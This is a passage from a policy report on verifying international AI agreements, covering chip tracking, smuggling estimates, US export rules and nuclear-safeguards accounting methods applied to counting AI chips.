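Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than looking for data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so the size of any single building matters less. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip is registered, inspectors need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement starts. Tracking also keeps working if the threshold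 falls and a forbidden run requires fewer chips, because each chip has its own entry. If tracking failed, they say, the parties could halt production at the handful of plants involved. This judgement covers only technical feasibility, not the commercial and sovereignty problems, which would be enormous if TSMC were shut down.

All of this assumes that the system covers the factories where chips are made. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models strict US enforcement of its controls on China. In 2030, American computing capacity would be 17 times what Chinese firms had access to if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew fast. A register that started recording chips at TSMC's plants in Taiwan would miss the Chinese-made chips that account for this difference. China would have to admit inspectors to its factories for the register to include them. Of the eight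 proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

### Checking where a chip is

Using manufacturer records costs little because they already exist, but they usually stop at an early buyer. A registry would also cover later owners, provided each of them reports honestly. Both kinds of record show only where a chip should be, so someone still has to check that it is there.

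The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared ways of tracking chips in September 2026. It considered visits by inspectors, inspection of chips sent by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, including satellite positioning. It asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

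Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that only it holds. The landmark measures the round-trip time *t*. If *v* is the signal's speed, the chip's distance *d* cannot be more than

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time means the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is therefore within about 200 kilometres of it. If smugglers had moved the chip to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would have taken at least 26 milliseconds. Using several servers at different known locations narrows down where the chip could be.

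A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip can look farther away than it is, never nearer. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network was busy, so someone has to go and look. A missing reply is even harder to interpret, because a broken chip and a smuggled chip that has been unplugged both fail to reply.

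The method also depends on each chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for instance by having another device answer from where the chip is supposed to be. They think today's chips probably need better protection against tampering before an agreement could rely on remote checks. Inspectors could start physical inspections immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave, but states would have to let them in.

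CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) concludes that location verification would have "a feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns of serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location pings did. The paper recommends pings as the main method, with inspectors following up the leads. A trusted third party would run the servers, and a single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it was sold.

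CSET's simulation dealt with smugglers, but an inspectorate checking a state would face a different opponent. A government with a million chips in its own buildings has time, laboratories and plenty of spare chips to practise extracting keys on. Inspectors might also have to visit those buildings anyway to check what the chips are doing, and counting the chips during those visits would then add little cost. Physical inspection therefore looks considerably better for checking a state than it did in the simulation.

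Location verification is also imprecise. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait. Nor would it reveal that a state had moved 32,500 chips from a declared data centre to an undeclared warehouse across town.

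A commercial version is already running. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, but gave no date for the requirement. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It covers just over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the world's stock. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from server data and communication delays. The software is free, and customers may have good reason to adopt it. One reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would promise to install it if that helped its customers get approval for chips.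 But a chipmaker that checks on its own customers has a conflict of interest, which is why CSET wants a third party in charge.

### How many chips escape the controls

Sastry and colleagues called compute excludable, meaning that people can be prevented from getting it. US export controls have tested that claim since October 2022, when the government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of the AI compute in China.

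Nobody counted these chips, so the figure depends heavily on Epoch's method. Epoch made two estimates, one from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from evidence of chips on sale in China. The two should roughly agree, since nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold.

To estimate diversion, Epoch collected public allegations from indictments and journalism, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company. The other concerns chips apparently missing from data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

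The second adjustment matters most. Epoch assumed that investigators and reporters had found about a quarter of all diversion, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Each known diverted chip represents ten in total at the 10 percent rate and 1.25 at the 80 percent rate. Epoch had no direct evidence for the rate and based it partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It reasoned that chip diversion is more likely to be detected than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The diversion estimate was about 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

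They estimated resale by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sold. They assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each usually selling from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. They raised the upper sales figure for the months in 2025 when the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Reporters had found that one seller sold about $400 million worth of chips in that period. They then scaled up the total, assuming that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. This gave about 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

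The final figure is a weighted average that gives more weight to the diversion estimate, where the evidence is more specific. Epoch notes that averaging narrows the interval and raises the median. The narrowing would be justified if the two estimates had independent errors, but some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the real uncertainty is likely to be wider than the published range. The think tank CNAS estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Agreement with these estimates is only mildly reassuring, because Epoch adapted its resale model from the CNAS one and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

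Other evidence supports this finding but doesn't establish the total. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, traces likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. An inspectorate could use the same kinds of records to check a state's declaration.

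Whether chips are excludable enough depends on the purpose. Smuggled chips were only about 3 percent of the world's stock, so the controls kept most advanced chips out of China, and that may be enough to preserve an American lead. But the controls are far too leaky for a system that has to detect 32,500 missing chips. Even the low end of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is nine times that number, and the median, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is twenty times. Working together at 40 percent of peak speed, 660,000 H100-equivalents would complete 10^26 operations in about four and a half days.

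They almost certainly don't work together. Reporters found vendors in China selling dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, and one order of 2,000 was large enough to stand out. A government determined to cheat could buy up scattered chips, but this would take time and leave traces.

The smuggling record is also a slightly unfair test of what an agreement could do, because export controls rely on the exporter's records alone. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, and no Chinese authority reports their arrival to Washington. Under a treaty that both countries had joined, China would have to declare its imports, and a shipment that disappeared in Malaysia would leave an unmatched entry in the records. That would make smuggling by companies much harder, but it would do less against a government that smuggled chips itself and left them out of its reports.

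### The November rule on overseas data centres

A company that can rent chips in another country has no need to smuggle them. Epoch's estimate leaves out Chinese customers' use of foreign data centres because US rules generally allowed it at the time. That changed on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

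Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule sets the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit applies to linked data centres together, which stops a provider from avoiding it by splitting one large customer across several connected buildings.

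The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after it has installed its chips. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It also tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging plants must make on some foreign chip designers, a step towards supervision at the start of the supply chain.

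In compute accounting, the user of a chip now matters as well as its location. The state in the worked example could truthfully declare all its chips and rent another 32,500 abroad for its undeclared run, which even a perfect count at home would not detect. A register therefore has to list large customers alongside owners and sites. Customers are harder to verify than chips, because a company can hide its ownership behind subsidiaries, and the rule leaves it to chip sellers and data centres to investigate their customers.

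### The chip-tracking bills

Congress may soon require exporters to secure advanced chips with some means of detecting diversion, under the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and ping-based location signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

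In mid-November the bill was one of three on chip security that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval lawmakers needed to attach three export-control bills, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of these measures had become law by 5 December.

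How useful the tracking is will depend on the details. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March mentions only "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for by moving chips in or out before the auditors arrived. The Commerce Department would choose among the permitted methods and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement would then apply only to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so it would not cover the millions that stay where they are or any chip in the United States.

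## Checking the records against a physical count

Inspectors have to compare the register with what is physically there. In many nuclear plants the two never match exactly, even when nobody has taken anything, so inspectors need a rule for deciding how large a difference is suspicious. Chips are much easier to count than plutonium, but counting them has its own problems.

### The material balance

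Each material balance area, a plant or part of one, has its own accounts. At the end of each period, usually a year, the operator measures what is inside and closes the balance:

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

*PB* is the physical stock at the beginning, *X* the increases, *Y* the decreases and *PE* the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. If an area starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900, it should hold 600. If the operator finds 580, the material unaccounted for is 20 kilograms. The figure can also be negative, which means that somebody measured or recorded something wrongly, because a plant can't gain plutonium without a source.

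The meaning of a 20-kilogram difference depends on the form of the material. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted for* distinguishes areas that hold items from areas that handle bulk material. A fuel assembly is an item, a bundle of closed metal rods with a serial number, which inspectors can count. If the books list 200 assemblies and the store holds 199, somebody has to find out whether there has been a mistake or a loss. Solutions, powders and gases are bulk material. They flow through pipes, stick to equipment and end up in waste, and the operator has to weigh, sample and analyse them. Every measurement has a small error, so some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal.

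Spent fuel changes from countable items to bulk material at a reprocessing plant, where the operator chops up the assemblies and dissolves them in acid to extract the plutonium. Before that, counting the assemblies can confirm that they are all present but reveals little about what is inside them. The plutonium figure in the books is only an estimate, which the reactor operator calculated from the fuel's history. The first good measurement comes after dissolution, and it often differs from the estimate. Accountants call this a shipper-receiver difference.

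For bulk material, inspectors judge MUF against its standard deviation, σ, which combines the measurement errors in all four parts of the balance. If the errors are independent,

$$\sigma_{MUF} = \sqrt{\sigma_{PB}^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_{PE}^2}$$

In a large plant, the errors in *X* and *Y* usually dominate, because far more material passes through in a year than the plant holds at any one time.

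### Eight tonnes of plutonium at one percent

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to handle roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's standard figure for the uncertainty of a balance at such a plant is 1 percent. On a year's throughput, the standard deviation alone is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors have to choose a threshold above which MUF triggers an alarm. If nothing is missing, MUF will vary around zero with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms down to 5 percent, they must set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. If someone has taken an amount *L*, MUF will vary around *L* instead, and it will exceed the threshold 95 percent of the time only if *L* is another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

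$$L = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma = 3.29 \times 80 \approx 263 \text{ kg}$$

The smallest loss that the balance reliably detects is therefore about 33 significant quantities. A lower threshold would catch smaller losses but cause more false alarms:

| Plutonium taken | Chance of an alarm, threshold 186 kg | Threshold 132 kg | Threshold 67 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 8 kg | 1.3% | 6% | 23% |
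| 80 kg | 9% | 26% | 56% |
| 132 kg | 25% | 50% | 79% |
| 263 kg | 83% | 95% | 99% |

No alarm threshold helps much in detecting a theft of 8 kilograms, because an alarm is hardly more likely after the theft than when nothing has been stolen. Only better measurements, or less material in each balance, would make the theft easier to detect.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington. Lyman (2005) revisited the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Miller had calculated that at Rokkasho, with one inventory a year, a loss would have to exceed 246 kilograms before inspectors could be confident it was real. This is slightly below 263 because it implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. Miller concluded that the IAEA could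 not meet its own detection goals at large plants handling bulk plutonium. The agency treated those goals as guidelines, but Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by them.

For a time, the IAEA used a looser target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what its instruments could detect at each plant. This target did not appear in the agency's revised criteria of 1991 or its 2001 glossary. Some people saw the change as a return to stricter standards, but Lyman suggests it may have been a way to hide how poorly accountancy performed. The measurement uncertainty was still 1 percent in 2001, so dropping the looser target did not make the stricter one achievable.

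Lyman would also accept more false alarms. He argues that the 5 percent guideline dates from the 1970s, and that people have tolerated many unnecessary airport searches since the attacks of September 2001. The comparison is imperfect, because a false alarm at an airport delays a traveler by a few minutes, while one in safeguards puts a government under suspicion of making a bomb. If the agency closed a hundred such balances a year with a 20 percent false alarm rate, it would have about twenty false alarms to investigate, and real diversions would be harder to pick out.

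### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

One remedy is to close the balance more often. The plant in the example handles 160 kilograms a week over 50 working weeks. One percent of that is 1.6 kilograms, and 3.29 times this is about 5.3 kilograms, so a weekly balance could detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity. Miller recommended weekly balances for the same reason.

A full physical inventory takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve discrepancies. Plants therefore use near-real-time accountancy, which estimates what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. These estimates add errors that the simple calculation leaves out.

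A patient thief could also take 160 grams a week, which is only a tenth of the weekly standard deviation but adds up to 8 kilograms in 50 weeks. Inspectors can look for this by adding up the weekly results. If each week's errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the year would be 1.6 × √50, or about 11 kilograms. The smallest reliably detected loss would then be 37 kilograms. But the errors from a badly calibrated instrument are in the same direction every week. If all the errors were like this, the standard deviation would be 80 kilograms again, and the extra balances would not have helped against slow theft.

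An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, gives some indication of how well this works in practice. In 2001 the plant's operator and officials of Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described its near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. A feed pipe to one of the accountancy tanks later leaked some 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. Nobody had stolen anything, but the deadline for detecting the loss of even one significant quantity was a month, and the plant's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly only in March 2005, about eight months after the leak began. Confirming the cause took another month. The safeguards staff still noticed the problem before the safety staff, several of whose instruments were faulty.

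The IAEA also backs up accountancy with seals and cameras. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they only need to check at later visits that the seal and the container are intact. Cameras record whether anyone has moved a cask or opened a hatch. A state trying to divert 8 kilograms of plutonium would have to hide the loss among the measurement errors and also get the metal or solution past the cameras. The 263-kilogram figure is therefore the limit of accountancy alone.

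The contribution of the other measures is difficult to quantify. Camera surveillance has no standard deviation, as a measurement does, and if a camera fails, inspectors can't use the pictures it did take to work out how much material is missing. Lyman found no report on Rokkasho's safeguards, then among the most advanced in the world, that claimed they would meet the detection goals. Members of the team that designed them said the most important factor was open cooperation between the agency, Japan and the operator, which an inspectorate can't count on from the states it worries about most.

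### The shortfalls at Tokai

Japan did cooperate, but its older plants at Tokai still had shortfalls that took years to explain. The first was at a plant that made fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium powder. After the plant opened in 1988, powder collected on the equipment and in cracks and corners, where staff could not easily recover it. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kilograms of plutonium.

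The operator believed that the plutonium was still inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled the powder. With help from the US laboratory at Los Alamos, it had built an instrument to measure the powder without opening them. But the instrument's uncertainty was about 15 percent, and 15 percent of 69 kilograms is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute publicised the dispute in 1994. The operator then shut the plant down and spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing the equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

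A second problem at Tokai was scrap left over from decades of making and researching fuel. Press reports put the plutonium in it at 100 to 150 kilograms. Moisture and other impurities made the radiation measurements uncertain by 10 to 50 percent. Even at 10 percent, the error on 150 kilograms would be nearly two significant quantities. In 1998 the IAEA announced a five-year programme to convert the scrap into a more uniform material that it could analyse properly.

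The largest figure came from the Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 Japan acknowledged that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than it had supposedly received in spent fuel. That was about 25 significant quantities, or nearly 3 percent of the plutonium the plant had processed. A few months later Japan reduced the unexplained part to 59 kilograms. It calculated that 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste, 12 had stayed in the fuel's metal casings, and 29 had decayed into the element americium. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since waste and casings are among the hardest things to measure.

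None of this is evidence that Japan diverted plutonium, and the glovebox clean-up strongly suggests that most of the first shortfall was powder in the equipment. But establishing that took more than two years after the dispute became public, while the agency's goal was to detect a loss within a month. A state that had diverted plutonium could give the same explanations and object to the same expensive clean-up, and inspectors would struggle for a long time to tell the difference.

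### Counting chips by sample

Chips don't have this problem because they are discrete items that don't dissolve or stick to pipes. A data centre with 50,000 chips on its books should have exactly 50,000. The balance for chips uses the same equation as the balance for plutonium, but the expected result is zero, so inspectors don't need a standard deviation to allow for measurement error. Sampling lets them check a million chips with surprisingly little work.

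Suppose that a state lists *N* chips and *d* of them are missing. An inspector picks *n* entries from the list at random and asks to see those chips. Each missing chip has a chance of about 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all *d* stay out is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the inspector is willing to overlook the gap with probability β, the number of checks must be

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/d}\right)$$

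With a million listed chips, 10,000 of them missing and β at 5 percent, the inspector needs about 300 checks. The number depends on how large a gap the inspector is looking for:

| Chips missing from a million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 97,500 | 31 |
| 32,500 | 93 |
| 10,000 | 300 |
| 8,000 | 375 |
| 1,000 | 2,992 |
| 100 | 29,513 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

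The first, second and fourth rows show how many missing chips monthly, quarterly and yearly inspections would have to detect, because that many H100s could complete 10^26 operations between visits. Fewer than 400 checks are enough in each case. The number of checks depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. If a state had only 10,000 chips and one percent were missing, inspectors would need about 295 checks. Checking a large stock of chips therefore takes relatively little work, unlike safeguarding a large stock of plutonium, which is harder than safeguarding a small one because the errors grow with the stock.

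The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the sample after the state has submitted its list, because otherwise the state will make sure that the chosen chips are there. The state must also be unable to move chips during the inspection, or it could show the same chips at one data centre on Monday and at another on Thursday. Spreading 300 checks randomly over a whole country would mean visiting most of the large sites at about the same time, so travel would probably cost more than the checks.

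The most important condition is that nobody can forge a chip's identity. A serial number on a label is easy to copy, and an empty housing looks much like a working chip once it is bolted into a server. If the state could supply convincing substitutes for 10,000 missing chips, an inspector could check all million entries and find nothing wrong. Nuclear inspectors worry about dummy fuel assemblies too, and use radiation detectors to check that an assembly contains what it should. An equivalent test for chips could use the same secret-key messages as location checks, perhaps with a short calculation that only that model of chip could finish in time.

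If every chip could answer such messages over a network, software could check all million chips in a few minutes, and inspectors would need the sample only to confirm that the replies came from real chips in the right buildings. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips had been computing.

### Broken, scrapped and resold chips

Some chips in a sample will also be absent for ordinary reasons. Suppose one chip in a hundred is away for repair on the day of the inspection. A sample of 300 will then include about three of them, and inspectors will find at least one chip missing 95 percent of the time, even if the state is honest. An absent chip therefore can't count as an alarm by itself. False alarms in a chip account come from poor record-keeping rather than imprecise instruments, so the operator has to be able to show where each absent chip is, such as on a repair bench or in a shipment.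 Inspectors need to follow up some of those explanations.

Writing off working chips as scrap could become the easiest way to cheat. If the state replaces its million chips every five years, it writes off 200,000 a year. If 5 percent of those still work and someone takes them away, the state gains 10,000 unlisted chips a year while its balance still comes to zero. An inspector who compares the list with the chips in the building will not notice, because the missing chips are no longer on the list.

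Nuclear rules keep waste in the accounts. Safeguards on nuclear material normally end only when the agency determines that the material is used up or too diluted to recover in practice. A similar rule for chips could require the operator to store every dead chip until an inspector has checked its identity and watched a machine crush it. This would be easier than measuring plutonium in waste, but a dead chip can't use its secret key to respond to a message, so inspectors would have to identify it by physical marks. A resold chip should stay in the seller's account until a matching entry appears in the buyer's.

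*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a form for these accounts. It looks for workable AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's verification tools. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of the nuclear material at a site with its type, quantity, location and form. Krawec's equivalent is the Hardware Inventory Report, in which a developer or data-centre operator would list its chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The developer or operator would submit the report in confidence to a central authority, as states submit their declarations to the IAEA.

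Including the other equipment is sensible because it allows a rough cross-check. A site with enough cooling and network switches for 40,000 chips but only 30,000 on its list would need to explain the difference. However, the proposal covers only hardware "in use". A balance also has to include spares in the warehouse, chips under repair and dead chips waiting for disposal, since those are the easiest to lose.

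Krawec rates the idea as having low feasibility for now because no authority has the power to demand the reports. Krawec gives a higher rating to voluntary reporting by developers and the highest to a public database of news and company announcements, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. Neither would produce the closing stock needed to calculate a balance.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

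The closest thing to a public balance for chips is for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. It was founded in 2023, so its opening stock was zero. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs. According to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data stoking China diversion concerns*, this figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs across Megaspeed's sites.

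| Entry | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 2023 | 0 |
| Plus imports to November 2025 | at least 136,000 |
| Minus departures | none made public |
| Minus closing stock, as Nvidia catalogued it | about 86,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **about 50,000** |

Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 chips had the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to have been newer models. Together, they could complete 10^26 operations in about 26 days at 40 percent of their peak speed.

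A gap of more than a third of imports is too large to be a rounding error, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in transit or in storage, and Megaspeed could have sold others lawfully. Nvidia's staff could have missed a site, or counted on a different date from the end date of the customs figures. A proper balance would settle these questions with records of departures and a full count on a fixed day, but nobody has published either. Epoch AI's model included the possibility that none of the chips had reached China.

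Megaspeed is accused of serving as a route for restricted chips into China. The company denies wrongdoing. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reported that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. But according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), US investigators had asked Nvidia for its sales records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia later barred Megaspeed from new purchases.

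In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence to buy American technology and will normally not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred. Malaysia's trade ministry and customs are investigating whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysian police have been investigating alleged chip diversion since April 2025, but the minister, Saifuddin, would not say whether they had found evidence of it, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

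The evidence about one machine is firmer. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a server system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, who founded Megaspeed. Bloomberg had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, matched the numbers to a system it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte said it did not know how the system reached China, and it would not name the customer or say whether Megaspeed was a customer. Megaspeed says that Huang left the company in August 2025.

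The serial numbers are good evidence that restricted chips moved from Malaysia to Shanghai, but they don't establish that Megaspeed sent them. Even if it did, 72 chips would be less than 0.2% of the gap. Serial numbers are still useful because they let Gigabyte trace a server to its buyer within days, which nobody could do by looking at a kilogram of plutonium powder. Gigabyte did so only because reporters had found the numbers first. If the Malaysian buyer had been required to show its stock to an inspector every quarter, the next full count should have revealed the missing system. A random sample would probably have missed a loss of only 72 chips unless the buyer's stock was small.

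Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported on 13 November 2026 that the firm would audit its inventory to account for all its restricted GPUs. The audit might finally close the balance, although outsiders would have good reason to want someone other than the company to do the counting. By then, a year had passed since the period covered by the import figures, which would have been far too late for an inspectorate working to the 90-day deadline in the worked example.

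### What follows a gap, and Iran since June 2025

When nuclear inspectors find a discrepancy, they first consider whether it is a mistake. They check the paperwork, measure again and ask the operator for an explanation. The state must send a special report if it believes material may have been lost, and the agency can ask for a special inspection with wider access. If these steps fail, the matter goes to the Board of Governors. This process depends on inspectors being able to get into the plant.

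Between inspections, the agency relies on what it calls continuity of knowledge. Seals, cameras and regular visits give it grounds to believe that a stock has not changed since it was last measured. If that continuity is lost, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement and have to find and measure the material again.

This has happened in Iran on a large scale. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in nine days later, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The agency's last figures, given in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report dated 4 June, are for the day the bombing began. It estimated that Iran then had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of those 440.9 kilograms, and the agency estimated the other 8 from Iran's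 declarations and the plants' past operating records.

At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency should normally verify such material every month. In June 2026, almost a year after the attacks, it reported that it could give no information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to enter the complex, but Iran refused, saying that continuing military threats made normal safeguards impossible.

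The latest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, describes much the same situation. Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story, reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September but still had no access to the bombed sites. Iran said that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, but affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November.

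Inspectors have never inspected the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due there the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The plant is on Iran's list of declared facilities, but the agency has no opening stock figure for it.

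None of this shows that Iran has diverted uranium. The agency cannot even calculate a MUF, because nobody has measured the closing stock. In January 2026 it told Iran that, without declarations and access, it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Even if inspectors return, the balance may never close, because the attacks may have buried or scattered some of the uranium and nobody measured what was lost. If inspectors find 380 kilograms, they may be unable to tell whether the other 61 are under rubble or somewhere else.

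Iran's centrifuges are even harder to account for. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and their parts, and would not be able to restore it. For uranium, inspectors could at least attempt an isotope balance, as they did in South Africa. But a workshop can keep making centrifuges as long as it has materials, and an inspector who arrives after a machine has left the building cannot tell that it was made.

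If inspectors lost access to a state's data centres for eighteen months, they could still look for the chips listed in the old register, and suppliers' records would cover most imports since. But any chips the state had made itself in the meantime would be as hard to trace as Iran's centrifuges.

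## Checking what declared chips are used for

A state could do an undeclared training run on chips that never leave their racks, so inspectors also have to check the record of operations, which is harder than counting chips.

### How nuclear material reveals its use

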